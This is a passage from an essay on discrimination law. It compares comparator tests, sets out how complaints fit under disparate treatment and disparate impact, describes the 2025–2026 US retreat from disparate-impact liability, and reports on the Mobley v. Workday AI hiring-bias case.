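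| Comparator | His salary | Bank's decision | Evidence of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ceteris paribus* | $36,000 | Refused | No |
| *Mutatis mutandis* | $42,000 | Accepted | Yes |

If the model estimated the pay penalty at $3,000 instead of $6,000, the second man would earn $39,000 and the bank would refuse him too. Neither comparison shows whether the salary rule is justified. The bank could still argue that people who earn less than $40,000 cannot afford the payments, and that the underpaid woman has no more money for them than anyone else on her salary.

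Alvarez and Ruggieri present the adjusted comparator as a response to Kohler-Hausmann's critique of imagining people who differ only in race. They don't claim it is always better, and they accept that the ordinary comparator is useful for detecting direct discrimination. The adjusted comparator doesn't always help complainants either. In the law school data, with 25 neighbours in each group, it lowered the number of possible cases of sex discrimination from 117 to 106.

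They defend their proposal by arguing that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions as well as treating similar people alike. That is a good reason to look at the pay gap, but a man with a higher salary is still not in a comparable situation for direct discrimination. The woman's evidence fits a claim of indirect discrimination better, because she can argue that the salary threshold puts women at a disadvantage.

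### Where the four complaints fit

The table shows how the doctrines usually apply in hiring and lending, where the law allows both kinds of claim.

| Complaint | Disparate treatment or direct discrimination | Disparate impact or indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| False | Fails | Can succeed if the rule excludes more of the group and lacks a justification |
| Unchanged-fact | Succeeds if the decision-maker used the group | Often succeeds, because the rule may be a poor guide to the relevant fact |
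| Changed-fact | Fails unless the decision-maker used the group | Usually fails if the rule measures something the job or loan requires |
| Past-injustice | Fails unless the decision-maker used the group | Depends mainly on whether the decision-maker can justify the rule |

The fit is imperfect because the law depends more on how group membership affected the decision than on whether the underlying fact would have changed. Suppose the company that needs Spanish speakers rejects every applicant who isn't Hispanic without giving them the exam. The French student's complaint is still a changed-fact complaint, but she now has a strong claim of disparate treatment, since the company judged her by her ethnicity. If the company had tested her Spanish instead, her complaint would probably fail.

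The law also does not protect everyone with an unchanged-fact complaint. The US Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids purposeful discrimination by officials, and the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law is not invalid simply because it affects one race more than another. When accurate witnesses testify only against Black defendants, the court may have no discriminatory purpose, which makes it hard for those defendants to win a constitutional claim.

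Complaints about past injustice fit discrimination law worst. Duke Power's workers had a strong case partly because the company didn't need its diploma requirement. If it had, the workers would probably have lost, even though the segregated schools that kept Black workers from getting diplomas would have been just as unjust. A justification defence depends on how useful the rule is, so it doesn't directly address Hellman's worry that a useful rule can compound an earlier wrong.

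### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can change what agencies enforce. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided to stop investigating disparate-impact complaints. A worker whose complaint involves a mediator, such as education or a test score, now has to find her own lawyer.

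The change in lending goes further. Since 1977, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised an "effects test", according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, and describes the rule as clarifying what the statute requires (CFPB, 2026). Under the new rule, the applicant who is out of work because of prejudiced employers has no claim against a bank that refuses everyone without a job. She would still have a claim if the bank accepted unemployed applicants from the other group. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to overturn the changes, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer,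 2026). Mortgage applicants may still be able to sue under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact.

Other agencies have dropped the doctrine for organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department rescinded its rule in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule at the health department. These changes matter more because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce such regulations. For example, a hospital might deny treatment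 to patients with unstable housing because they tend to miss appointments, and so exclude more Black patients. Under this part of federal law, the patients would now have to show that the hospital meant to discriminate.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, dated June 9, 2026, would narrow the doctrine in employment as well. It declares the EEOC's reading of Title VII unconstitutional and proposes three limits:

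- An employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
- A worker must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The worker must also identify an alternative that has less impact and serves the employer equally well, including in cost.

On this reading, almost any plausible mediator becomes a permitted variable. The state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities would no longer need a study showing that these analysts do better work. The disparity would count only as evidence that the government might have secretly wanted to exclude Black applicants.

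The opinion's main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race, and New Haven's discarded exam is a real example. But the proposed reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found that the company did not intend to discriminate and the Supreme Court said Congress was concerned with consequences as well as motives. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the facts of *Griggs* were suspicious, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts might have led someone to doubt the company's motives, but the Court did not rest its decision on that doubt.

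The opinion does not bind the courts, and Crowell & Moring warn employers that workers can still sue over disparate impact. The EEOC is also preparing to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, and had sent the proposal to the White House by October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review notes that the guidelines explain how employers can show that a test with a disparate impact is related to the job. If they are withdrawn, the statute would still require employers to show this, but employers and workers would have less guidance about what counts as proof.

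### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and received no offers. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let his disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. His case now depends on disparate-impact liability, which the government has stopped enforcing. The EEOC had earlier supported him, citing guidance on hiring software that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

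In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim for age discrimination. In age cases, a disparate-impact claim against a neutral rule can be easier to state than an individual comparison. An exact comparator for a 55-year-old with 30 years of experience would be a 30-year-old with the same experience, and no such person exists. In a disparate-impact claim, the applicants can instead compare how often the software screens out older and younger people.

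Workday argued that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, citing two appeals courts that had agreed, as HR Dive reports. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument and, in July 2026, refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday must also face claims under California law, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports, and federal agencies cannot withdraw those claims.

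The dispute has since turned to evidence. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature; 112 employers had, and nearly 500 had not.

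The missing ages are a serious problem for the plaintiffs because they prevent a direct comparison of rejection rates by age, though graduation dates might serve as a rough substitute. The similar outcomes are weaker evidence for Workday, because employers can reject people with or without the software, and the issue is whether the software makes rejection more common for older applicants. Judge Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for March 9, 2027.
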